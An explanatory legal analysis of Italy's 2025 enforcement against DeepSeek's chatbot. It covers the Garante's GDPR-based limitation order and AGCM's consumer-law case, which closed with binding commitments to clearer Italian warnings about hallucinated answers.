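# Italy's 2025 block on DeepSeek and its probe into the chatbot's hallucination warnings

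## What DeepSeek offered in Italy and which authorities could act

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer whose free chatbot drew millions of downloads within days in January 2025. Two Italian authorities opened cases against it that year. On 30 January the data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered the companies behind the chatbot to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. On 2 April the competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case on whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning that the chatbot's answers can be false. AGCM closed it in December 2025 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The two cases rest on different laws, and each authority had different things to establish and different measures to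 choose from.

### The companies and their services

Two companies run the chatbot. Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence develops AI services and controls Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. In its decision, AGCM (2025) described the Beijing company as the app's technical supplier, which provides the basic algorithms for the large language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text) and supports its overall architecture. Both Italian authorities brought proceedings against both companies, and AGCM treated them as one under the name DeepSeek. Neither company has an office or establishment outside China, which affects which authorities may act against them.

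DeepSeek offered the chatbot to the public as a web page and an app, both free. The web page, DeepSeek Chat, has been reachable from Italy since 2 November 2023, almost fifteen months before the Garante sent the company its questions on 28 January 2025. The app was released worldwide on 15 January 2025. DeepSeek did no advertising in Italy beyond posting news on its X, Discord and LinkedIn accounts.

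DeepSeek drew much more publicity in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), and said that it matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts that the app overtook ChatGPT at the top of the US iOS App Store within days. It also recounts that the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value in a single session on 27 January, as investors doubted that leading AI would keep needing so much expensive hardware. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), begins its account of the year with DeepSeek and the app's millions of downloads.

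DeepSeek distributes language models as well as a chatbot. The chatbot is a service that sends whatever a user types to the company, whose model produces the reply. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company keeps the data it collects in China. The models are open source, as Romano notes in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one. A university that runs a copy on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek. If another firm builds a downloaded model into its own product, the text goes to that firm, which is then responsible for how it handles the text. The Garante's order covers data processing by the two companies as part of the DeepSeek service, so it does not apply to copies that other people run. AGCM likewise examined the web page and the app.

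### The Garante and the GDPR

The Garante enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Italy. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing covers nearly anything done with that data, from collection and storage to deletion. The email address someone gives at registration is personal data, and so is a question about that person's illness if the company can link it to the account.

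Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order against DeepSeek, names both companies as controllers. A controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR. They include the consent of the person whose data is processed, the performance of a contract with that person, and the controller's legitimate interests where the person's interests do not outweigh them. One legal basis seldom covers everything a controller does, so regulators ask for the basis of each activity separately. A chatbot company, for example, might rely on its contract with the user to answer a question but need another basis for reusing the question to train its next model.

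Article 3(2)(a) extends the GDPR to companies outside the EU, including those based in China, that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It applies whether or not those people pay, so it can cover a free chatbot. The Garante relied on this provision. Such a company must generally appoint an EU representative under Article 27, a person or firm in the EU whom authorities and users can contact. Chapter V of the GDPR sets further conditions for sending personal data outside the EU.

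The Garante can open an inquiry after a complaint or on its own initiative. Its most drastic corrective power, under Article 58(2)(f), is to limit processing temporarily or permanently, up to an outright ban. Such an order binds the company but does not itself cut off a website, so the effect on users depends largely on how the company responds. A company that disobeys risks a fine under Article 83(5) of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Italian privacy code adds a criminal penalty.

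### AGCM and the Consumer Code

AGCM treated DeepSeek as a trader dealing with consumers and opened its case under Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code. Article 20 prohibits unfair commercial practices, meaning conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Article 21 covers misleading actions, such as a false statement about a product. Article 22 covers misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out or words unclearly something the consumer needs to know to decide. Here too, it made no difference that the service was free, because AGCM wanted to protect consumers' choice of whether, when and how to use it.

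AGCM found fault with DeepSeek's information about hallucinations, which it defines as outputs in which an AI model gives inaccurate, misleading or invented information in response to a user's input. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot for a court ruling that supports her claim against a landlord, and receive a case number, a date and a passage from a judgment that no court ever issued. Nothing in the answer reveals the error, so unless someone has told her to check, she may well take it to a lawyer or the landlord. AGCM accepted that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations, so it examined the narrower question of how DeepSeek worded and placed its warnings.

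If AGCM finds an infringement, Article 27 of the Code allows it to prohibit the practice and, in a national case, impose a fine of up to €10 million. Under Article 27(7), a company can seek to end the case earlier by offering commitments, which are measures to remedy the problem. If AGCM accepts them, they become binding and the case closes with no finding of infringement. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of up to €10 million and, after repeated breaches, a suspension of its business for up to thirty days. It is unclear how much a suspension would affect a company with no premises in Italy.

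### AGCom and the Digital Services Act

A third authority, the communications regulator Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCom), also claimed jurisdiction over the hallucination case. AGCom coordinates Italy's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online intermediaries such as platforms, hosts and search engines. The act requires intermediaries to have clear terms of service and bars online platforms from deceiving or manipulating their users. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A coordinator can also ask a court to restrict access to a service temporarily, but only in serious cases that involve a crime threatening people's lives or safety, and only after other measures have failed.

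All of this assumes that the service is an intermediary, which is far from obvious for a chatbot, because it composes its own text rather than storing what other people have written, as a host does. When AGCM asked for AGCom's opinion in October 2025, AGCom replied that DeepSeek's chatbot works in practice as a search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act. It declined to give the opinion and reserved the right to act itself. AGCM disagreed and kept the case. Its best argument is that the Act defines an online search engine as a type of intermediary service, so AGCom needed to show first that the chatbot was an intermediary, and comparing it to a search engine was not enough.

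### The ChatGPT precedent

The Garante had already blocked ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot, released it on 30 November 2022 and suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that ten days after the breach it imposed a temporary limitation under Article 58(2)(f), the provision it would later use against DeepSeek. The 11 April order suspended the ban and required OpenAI to take several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI cooperated, and Christakis and Raj mention fuller privacy notices and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The block ended within weeks.

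The inquiry lasted much longer, and on 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It had concluded that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the breach, had shown no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had informed people poorly and had no age checks. It also faulted OpenAI for not carrying out the 2023 information campaign and ordered a new six-month one.

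The court of first instance in Rome, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), suspended that fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's whole decision. The judge ruled only that the Garante was no longer the competent authority when it adopted the decision in November 2024. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

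Her reasoning relies on the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state and its processing affects people in several, that state's authority takes the lead and adopts the decision in cooperation with the others. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could then act for its own territory. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceedings, the Irish authority notified OpenAI that it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its main or only EU establishment.

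The Garante argued that this changed nothing for infringements that had already ended by then. It had sent the file on the continuing ones to Ireland and kept the rest. The judge rejected the distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an establishment before a final decision. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the judge took "mainly" to mean that it could also arise with finished ones. She added that if competence depended on whether an infringement had ended, a court would have to examine the substance of the case just to determine which authority should have handled it.

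Scholars have criticised the ruling. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a European Law Blog article summarised for the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, argues that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot punish that conduct, no authority can. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned, and presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. The criticism seems strong, because on this reading a company could avoid liability for its launch period by opening a subsidiary in time, though the 2019 opinion gives the judge solid support for transferring a pending case. For now OpenAI owes nothing under the Italian decision, and the Rome judgment leaves open whether the company broke the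 law. The Garante's web page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) carries only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the text.

The Rome court's judgment for OpenAI does not undo the order against DeepSeek. DeepSeek has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so the Garante could act in January 2025 without waiting for the Irish or any other authority. About a dozen European authorities have also been looking into the company. Appointing an EU representative would not transfer the case, because a representative does not count as an establishment, but opening a recognised subsidiary in another member state might. On the Rome court's reasoning, any case against DeepSeek still awaiting a final decision would then pass to that state's authority, and OpenAI's successful challenge could be repeated against any fine the Garante imposed afterwards.

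## How the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data

The Garante issued order no. 33 on 30 January 2025, two days after it first questioned DeepSeek. According to *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, by D'Ottavio, a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, the questions followed a complaint from Altroconsumo, one of Italy's leading consumer organisations. Altroconsumo had studied the chatbot's terms and how it worked, and alleged serious violations of the GDPR.

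### The questions, the reply and the check

On 28 January the Garante wrote to both companies, citing a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. According to its press release of that day, *IA* (2025), the Garante asked which personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked what information they used to train their models. If they collected personal data by web scraping (copying material from websites automatically), they had to explain how they informed the people concerned, including those who had never opened an account. The companies had 20 days to reply, until 17 February.

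DeepSeek replied on 29 January. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its processing. In a second press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". The release dates the reply's arrival to 30 January, but the order gives 29 January along with a registry number.

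The app disappeared from both stores before the order was issued. Pollina reported for Reuters in *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy* that it was unavailable in both on Wednesday 29 January. TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* (2025) gives the same date and includes screenshots of both stores from 30 January. In its later consumer case, AGCM (2025) relied on DeepSeek's own account that it withdrew the app voluntarily at some point after 29 January.

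On 30 January the Garante checked for itself and could no longer find the app in the Apple and Google stores. The QR code on DeepSeek's website that used to lead there did not work either. The website was still open, however, and according to a notice there, registration "may be busy" because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on the service, but registered users could log in normally. DeepSeek was therefore still serving people in Italy who already had an account, and the obstacle for new users was a cyberattack rather than a restriction on users in Italy. The Garante adopted its order the same day.

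### Why the open website mattered

The Garante's power under Article 3(2)(a) GDPR depended on whether DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy. The Garante concluded that it "unquestionably" was, based on the open website and the registered users.

Under Recital 23, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a website's mere accessibility from the EU does not prove an intention to offer services there. Signs of that intention can include the use of a local language or currency. DeepSeek had no Italian version, charged nothing and did not advertise in Italy, and the Garante did not discuss any of this in its order.

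DeepSeek's own reply is better evidence that the Garante had jurisdiction. DeepSeek could remove the app from the Italian stores only because the app had been available there for free since its worldwide release two weeks earlier. Developers choose the countries where the stores list their apps, so DeepSeek chose to offer the app in Italy, even if it did so by selecting every country. It also kept serving registered users after the Garante had told it about them. The Garante's conclusion on jurisdiction therefore seems right, although it gave only part of the case for it.

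### What the Garante found

Article 31 requires a company to cooperate with the authority when asked. The Garante found a breach because DeepSeek's reply did not clarify the main aspects of its processing. DeepSeek could have explained what data it held and where while still disputing jurisdiction. This weakens two objections it could have raised, that it answered 19 days early and that disputing jurisdiction is a legitimate answer.

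The next finding concerns Articles 12 to 14, on what a company must tell people about the use of their data and how clearly. Article 13 applies to data that people provide themselves, and Article 14 to data from other sources, such as scraped websites. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and lacked some of the required information. Romano explains that people can give valid consent only to something they understand, so the policy should be in the language of the country where the company provides the service. The order dates this policy 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself. This is evidently an error for 5 December 2024, the date that Christakis and Raj give. The English translation repeats the error.

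Under Article 6, the Garante objected that the policy did not state the legal basis for each processing activity. This finding is about disclosure. The Garante did not examine, for example, whether DeepSeek could rely on legitimate interests to train models on users' questions, and it could hardly have done so in two days. It had asked for the legal basis and received no answer, and the GDPR requires the company to show that it has one.

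The Garante inferred from these gaps that DeepSeek had breached Chapter III, which contains people's rights to see, correct and erase their data and to object to its use. For example, a user who wants DeepSeek to stop training on her conversations can withdraw her consent at any time if the company relies on it, but if the company relies on legitimate interests, she has to object, and it may refuse if it has compelling grounds. Unless she knows the company's legal basis, she does not know which right to use. The Garante did not cite any user whose request DeepSeek had ignored.

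The Article 27 breach was the simplest to find because DeepSeek had no EU representative, and the Garante needed little more once it had decided that the GDPR applied. The remaining finding, under Article 32 on security, concerned the storage of data in China and is the weakest.

### A "definitive" order in an open investigation

The Garante imposed a "definitive" limitation on the processing of data about people in Italy, "as a matter of urgency", and said that it still had to complete its investigation. A definitive limitation has no end date and lasts until the Garante lifts it or a court annuls it. The Garante reserved any further decision, which could include a fine, for the end of the investigation.

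The Garante had chosen a temporary limitation for ChatGPT in 2023. It did not explain in the order why it chose differently for DeepSeek, though D'Ottavio attributes the urgent measure to DeepSeek's lack of cooperation and the concrete risk to users. A temporary measure also makes most sense when the company is willing to negotiate over how to lift it. DeepSeek had just said that the law did not apply to it, so the Garante had little reason to expect negotiations or to wait out the remaining 18 days of the deadline it had set.

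The Garante took a legal risk by declaring the processing unlawful as well as freezing it as a precaution. It based that finding on a privacy policy, a short letter and a look at the website, and a court might have asked why it needed to decide the matter before investigating.

D'Ottavio reads the order as barring DeepSeek from collecting, using or storing the data of users in Italy until it has resolved the problems. The Garante did not order DeepSeek to delete the data it already had or fine it for the breaches the regulator had found, but disobeying the order could bring both a fine and a criminal penalty. DeepSeek could challenge the order in an ordinary court within 60 days of receiving it, twice the period for a company based in Italy.

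### Is storage in China a security breach?

Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, such as encryption. In a single sentence, the Garante found that DeepSeek's storage of the data in China, as described in its privacy policy, violates the GDPR's safeguards, "in particular" Article 32. The Garante did not name a missing security measure, a leak or a case of access by the Chinese state.

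Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek's December 2024 privacy policy said where the company stored data. According to *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it did not. The Garante and D'Ottavio both read the policy as stating that the data was in China. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*, which compares the policy with the February 2025 version, also treats storage in China as already disclosed in the older one. The IAPP article is probably mistaken.

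The Garante did not cite Article 45 or Article 46 of the GDPR, which are among the Chapter V rules on transferring data outside the EU. Article 45 allows transfers to a country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately. The Commission has made no such decision for China. Without one, Article 46 generally requires safeguards, often standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that the sender and recipient both sign.

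It had a good reason, because these rules may not apply when someone in Italy types a question into a Chinese website. The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out three conditions in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), all of which must hold:

- a company (the exporter) is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question;
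- the exporter sends the data, or makes it available, to another company (the importer);
- the importer is in a country outside the EU.

The guidelines illustrate this with Maria, who lives in Italy and orders a dress from a foreign clothing site, entering her name and address. The site's owner has no presence in the EU but targets customers there. Because Maria is a customer supplying her own data, there is no exporter and no transfer, though the shop must still follow the rest of the GDPR. The standard clauses help explain why there is no transfer, since they are a contract between two organisations and Maria is an individual.

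Like Maria, DeepSeek's users give their data directly to a company outside the EU. Christakis and Raj conclude that an authority relying on the transfer rules in such a case is "on thin ice", and they call the Garante "much more precise" than Berlin's data protection commissioner, who invoked Article 46 against DeepSeek in June 2025. They add that DeepSeek must still comply with the rules on legal basis, information, security and the EU representative.

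Romano takes the opposite view. She argues that because China has no adequacy decision, DeepSeek must offer safeguards of the kind listed in Article 46. She is concerned that although Chinese law also requires consent for many uses of personal data, cooperation with the state can override that requirement, and the government has broad powers of access. That risk is the same whether a user sends her question straight to Hangzhou or a subsidiary in Dublin forwards it, so it seems odd that only the second route should trigger the stricter rules. Still, Romano assumes that there is a transfer and does not address the EDPB's first two conditions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a court would need some reason to depart from them.

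A narrower argument is consistent with the guidelines. The law firm Allen & Overy's *EDPB adopts draft guidelines on the GDPR provisions on international transfers* points out that a company outside the EU can itself be subject to the GDPR under Article 3(2), and can therefore be an exporter. If DeepSeek collects a question from Maria and then passes it to another Chinese company, collecting it is not a transfer, but passing it on can be. South Korea's regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions to a company outside its group. There could also be a transfer if Hangzhou DeepSeek gives users' data to Beijing DeepSeek, although neither the order nor AGCM's decision shows that it does.

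The Garante was probably right to leave the transfer rules out of its order, given what it knew in January 2025. Without them, the finding rests on Article 32 alone, which can support it only with more evidence. The EDPB accepts that storing data in another country can create security risks even without a transfer, for instance through excessive government access, and that a company must take these risks into account. But the Garante would need to assess both the risk and DeepSeek's precautions, and the order assesses neither.

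The missing representative and the inadequate privacy policy are breaches in their own right, so the order does not depend on the finding about storage in China. For DeepSeek, though, that finding matters more than the others. The company can translate a policy or appoint a representative in a few weeks, but if storage in China is itself unlawful, it would have to move its Italian users' data elsewhere.

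### What happened after the order

The limitation took effect only when the companies received the order. According to the Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the Garante asked the Italian embassy in Beijing to help deliver it. The embassy sent the order to the Chinese foreign ministry, but warned that it could not guarantee that the Chinese authorities would deliver it or reply. The Garante eventually concluded that DeepSeek had received the order, because the company had been in contact about it, but does not say when DeepSeek received it. The start date of the limitation is therefore not public, and neither is the end of the 60-day appeal period, which would have been 31 March 2025 if DeepSeek had received the order on the day the Garante adopted it.

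No appeal by DeepSeek against order no. 33 is publicly known. The annual report mentions none, though it does mention an appeal against the next decision it describes, which concerned an American company's conversational AI service. DeepSeek may well have let the deadline pass, which would be consistent with its claim that EU law does not apply to it.

DeepSeek told the Garante that blocking access from Italy was technically impossible. This is hard to believe, because websites routinely restrict access by country using IP addresses, which identify a user's internet connection and usually reveal its country. DeepSeek later promised AGCM that it would show its terms of use in Italian whenever it detected an Italian IP address. It could use the same method to show those visitors a page saying that the service is unavailable. Some people would get around the block with a VPN, which makes a connection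 appear to come from another country, but most would not bother.

The Garante nevertheless credits DeepSeek with having partially complied by removing the app from the Italian stores. Its order records that the app was already gone, so at most DeepSeek complied by not putting it back. The removal also did not affect the website or copies of the app already installed.

There is no public order requiring Italian internet providers to block the site. The Garante addressed order no. 33 only to the two companies, and its account of the case in the annual report mentions no further step against the website.

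DeepSeek fixed some of the problems. Two weeks after the order, DeepSeek (2025) published a new privacy policy that named Hangzhou DeepSeek as the controller and added terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Asia Business Daily noted that the data stayed in China and users still had no way to opt out of its collection. By December 2025, according to Christakis and Raj, the policy had a table matching each purpose to a legal basis and a fuller list of users' rights. It also acknowledged that DeepSeek used personal data, including data from online sources, to train its models. But it did not explain how the company collected the online data, which the Garante had asked about in its first letter, and it gave Europeans no clear way to refuse the use of their data for training specifically. DeepSeek (2026) updated the policy again on 10 February 2026.

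DeepSeek appointed an EU representative almost four months after the order, and the Greek data protection authority seems to have had more to do with it than the Garante. The Greek authority issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025, and a week later DeepSeek informed the authority that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The appointment remedies the breach of Article 27 of the GDPR from then on. DeepSeek's new policies address much of the criticism under Articles 6 and 12 to 14, at least on paper, but the company still stores users' data in China.

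The Garante has not announced the end of its investigation, a fine or the lifting of the limitation, so it is unknown whether any of this has satisfied it. Christakis and Raj described the ban as still in force in January 2026. The Garante writes in its annual report that talks about DeepSeek continue in an EDPB task force on generative AI, and its press summary of 2 July 2026 lists the limitation but no later decision.

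The latest dated evidence that the chatbot remained accessible is from 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, when AGCM officials tested it. They asked it in Italian how it was and had it explain Pythagoras' theorem, and it answered. Six days later, AGCM made DeepSeek's promises about its Italian warnings binding for an unlimited period, which makes sense only if the site continues to serve people in Italy. However, AGCM's decision describes the app as withdrawn from the Italian stores, and neither DeepSeek nor the Garante has announced its return.

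## How the competition authority obtained clearer warnings about false answers

AGCM opened its case, PS12942, two months after the Garante's order. This time DeepSeek hired lawyers, attended a hearing and negotiated the wording of its warnings.

### From an unanswered notice to a binding decision

AGCM officials saved copies of DeepSeek's web pages on 11 March 2025, and AGCM opened the case on 2 April. AGCM tried to send the opening notice to both companies but received no confirmation of delivery. Its rules allow it to publish a notice instead, so it did not need the diplomatic route that the Garante took. It published the notice on 16 June in its weekly bulletin, the *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025), and announced the case the same day. DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Italy regulator probes DeepSeek over false information risks* (2025).

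In the notice, AGCM gave DeepSeek 30 days to answer several questions, including how many people in Italy had used the chatbot up to 1 March 2025 and whether DeepSeek had expressly included Italy when it uploaded the app to the app stores. The second answer would have helped to settle whether DeepSeek was targeting Italy, which the Garante had hardly argued. DeepSeek replied on 22 September, more than three months after the notice was published. AGCM's decision gives neither answer and mentions no penalty for the delay.

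DeepSeek asked to see the file on 27 August, and its lawyers, from Fieldfisher's Milan office, offered a first set of commitments shortly before a hearing on 16 September. They improved the offer on 22 September and again on 21 November. AGCM accepted the last version on 16 December in decision no. 31784, twelve days before its 270-day deadline, and published the decision on 5 January 2026. DeepSeek probably cooperated because AGCM wanted much less than the Garante. A few lines of Italian text and a translation would satisfy AGCM, and DeepSeek could keep serving the same users.

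### Why choosing a free chatbot is a "commercial decision"

The rules on unfair practices protect consumers' commercial decisions. In its opening notice, AGCM treated the choice of DeepSeek over a competing chatbot as a commercial decision, even though DeepSeek's users pay nothing. It cited Italian rulings under which a decision can qualify without a price or a standard contract. In one of them, from December 2019, the regional administrative court for Lazio reasoned that messages about a free service can still "hook" consumers. DeepSeek also benefits from its free users, because under its terms of use, updated in March 2026, it may use their questions to improve its services unless they opt out (DeepSeek, 2026).

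AGCM argued that anyone choosing a chatbot needs to know that its answers can be false. Without a clear warning, a user may choose DeepSeek because she wrongly believes she can rely on it fully, and may then act on a false answer. AGCM considered the omission especially serious because people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about their health, money or legal rights.

The only notice in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the conversation was in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages had no warning. DeepSeek did admit in its terms of use that answers "may contain errors or omissions", and advised users to consult professionals on medical, legal and financial matters. But the terms were only in English, and to find them users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link under "Legal & Safety". The terms therefore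 hurt DeepSeek more than they helped it, because they showed that it knew about the problem and had explained it where few people would look.

AGCM gave no example of a user misled by the notice, and it did not need one, because a practice can be unfair if it is merely likely to distort the average consumer's choices. The weakest part of its theory is its assumption about how much that consumer already knows. By 2025 many people had presumably heard that chatbots make mistakes, as the French AI company Mistral argued when AGCM brought a similar case against it. But someone who vaguely knows this may not expect a chatbot to invent a court ruling with a case number. AGCM closed both cases without deciding how much the average consumer knows.

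In the technical part of its defence, as AGCM summarises it, DeepSeek argued that hallucinations affect the whole industry, that no provider has found a way to eliminate them and that it was already working to reduce them. It trained its models on several public datasets and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up sources while preparing an answer. None of this answers the allegation, which was about warnings, and users have a greater need for a clear warning if no provider can eliminate hallucinations.

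DeepSeek also argued that it had warned users well enough before the case began. It cited the notice under the input box and a similar English line in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. This was its better argument, but it depends on what an Italian user would have learned from those notices.

### The old notice and the new one

The table compares the notice that someone typing a question in Italian would have seen under DeepSeek's input box in March 2025 with the one the company promised, using the features that AGCM examined.

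| | Old notice | New notice |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "AI-generated, for reference only" | In translation: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." |
| Language | English, whatever language she uses | Italian if she writes in Italian |
| Placement | Under the input box | Under the input box, with a similar notice on the sign-up page |
| Link to the terms | None; the link is at the bottom of the home page | Clicking the notice opens the terms |

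The warning's content has improved most. "For reference only" is vague, and the tenant could take it to mean that the answer is as dependable as a reference book. The new notice gives her an instruction and the reason for it. AGCM singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. Even so, "inaccuracies" is a mild word for an invented court judgment. AGCM could have pressed DeepSeek to mention invented information, which is part of the authority's own definition of hallucinations.

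The warning now appears in the language of the question, which is also a clear gain and helps Italian speakers abroad too. Its placement in the chat window has barely changed, although AGCM also credited the new notice's colour, font and size. The warning added to the sign-up page matters more because, on AGCM's theory, the consumer's decision is whether to use DeepSeek at all, and this warning reaches her before she makes it.

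The notice links to the fuller explanation in the terms, but it isn't labelled as a link, so users may never click on it. The new version is better overall, but AGCM cites no test of whether users who see it check the chatbot's answers more often.

### What else DeepSeek promised

DeepSeek's final offer, *Formulario impegni* (2025), is a binding part of AGCM's decision. On the sign-up page, the notice about accuracy appears before the registration button, with links to the terms of use and privacy policy. Answers on medical, legal or financial matters end with an additional warning in Italian that AI generated the answer and the user should check it. The tenant would therefore see a warning below the ruling as well as under the input box.

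DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian in full, which AGCM noted would be the site's first adaptation to any one country. The Italian terms appear by default for visitors with an Italian IP address, whatever language they write in. DeepSeek did not promise an Italian notice in the chat to those who write in English. The translation also does not make the terms more favourable. Under the English version of March 2026, Chinese law applies and disputes go to the courts at Hangzhou DeepSeek's registered office, though consumers keep any rights they cannot waive by contract.

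DeepSeek committed to training the relevant staff in Italian consumer law through workshops and continuing support. AGCM leaves this commitment out of its summary, but it is binding, like the rest of the document.

The most ambitious promise is to reduce hallucinations themselves, with measures at three stages:

- Before and during pre-training, when a model learns from a very large body of text, DeepSeek filters out low-quality data.
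- In post-training, which refines the model's behaviour, it uses specially written questions and answers. It also uses a reward model, a system that scores answers, to penalise hallucinations.
- When people use the chatbot, it can search the internet for current information, and the search system gives priority to authoritative sources.

AGCM attached "particular importance" to this work and described it as an experiment in the self-correction of AI models. But it is hard to see what DeepSeek must achieve, because the company set no target for the rate of hallucinations, gave no current rate and named no test for measuring one. DeepSeek also describes much of the work as already done, saying it "has built" the questions and answers, "has optimised" the reward model and "has equipped" the model with live search. AGCM's summary puts most of these measures in the future tense, which makes them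 sound newer than they are.

AGCM could therefore check whether DeepSeek had taken the steps it listed, but it could hardly tell whether those steps had made the chatbot more accurate. This does not undermine the decision, because AGCM considered the new notices and terms sufficient on their own and treated the technical work as a bonus.

### Deadlines and evidence of compliance

DeepSeek had 90 days from AGCM's acceptance, until 16 March 2026, to carry out the commitments. AGCM also ordered it to report, within 120 days of receiving the decision, on what it had done. If DeepSeek received the decision on the day it was adopted, the report was due on 15 April. DeepSeek faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million if it does not comply. AGCM can also reopen the case if DeepSeek breaks its commitments, if the relevant facts change, or if DeepSeek supplied incomplete or misleading information.

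The best public evidence of compliance is AGCM's press release *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (30 April 2026), which covers DeepSeek, Mistral and a third service, Nova AI. After describing the companies' commitments, AGCM states that permanent warnings in Italian "have therefore been added" below the chat windows. The word "therefore" leaves it unclear whether AGCM checked the sites or inferred the change from the commitments.

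DeepSeek updated its English terms on 27 March, eleven days after the 90-day deadline. The updated terms warn that answers may be wrong and mention labels that identify AI-generated content, but they contain nothing specific to Italy. The Italian terms do not appear in web searches, though this proves little if only visitors in Italy see them by default. DeepSeek has not published a compliance report, and there is no sign that AGCM has fined it or reopened the case. DeepSeek has probably added the notices, but outsiders cannot tell how much of its technical promise it has kept.

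### Is DeepSeek a search engine?

AGCM had to ask AGCom for an opinion because DeepSeek's conduct took place online. On 6 November, AGCom explained in its *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025) why it refused and why it claimed the case for itself under the Digital Services Act. It relied on Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, under which companies may provide AI systems as intermediary services or as parts of them. The recital's example is a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single answer from several sources.

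AGCom found that DeepSeek fits this description. When the "Search" button in its chat window is on, the chatbot collects material from other people's websites and combines it into one answer. In AGCom's view, this makes DeepSeek a gateway to online information that is gradually replacing traditional search engines' lists of links. AGCom also called for an update to its cooperation agreement with AGCM to settle which of them handles such cases.

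AGCM replied that web search is an optional function of the chatbot. When its officials tested the chatbot in December, it answered "how are you?" with a greeting, whereas Google listed results about a song by Dalida. For Pythagoras' theorem, the chatbot drew on what it had learned in training. AGCM added that even with the search function on, DeepSeek searches the web only for questions that need it, and that people also use it to write poems or code.

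On whether the chatbot is an intermediary, AGCM noted that the Act recognises three kinds of intermediary service: carrying data across a network, storing it temporarily to speed up delivery, and hosting what users provide. AGCom had not shown which of these DeepSeek offers. Under Recital 119, AI systems *may* be intermediary services, which does not settle whether any particular chatbot is one.

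The European Commission has since moved closer to AGCom's position on search. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which qualifies because one way it can respond to questions is by searching the web. ChatGPT also writes poems and explains theorems without searching, so AGCM's tests would not have kept it out of the category.

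Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search are only part of its EU audience. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. DeepSeek could fall under the Act with fewer than 45 million users, because smaller search engines also have general duties. ChatGPT already had those duties before its designation, according to Help Consumatori's *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox, Commissione europea* (2026).

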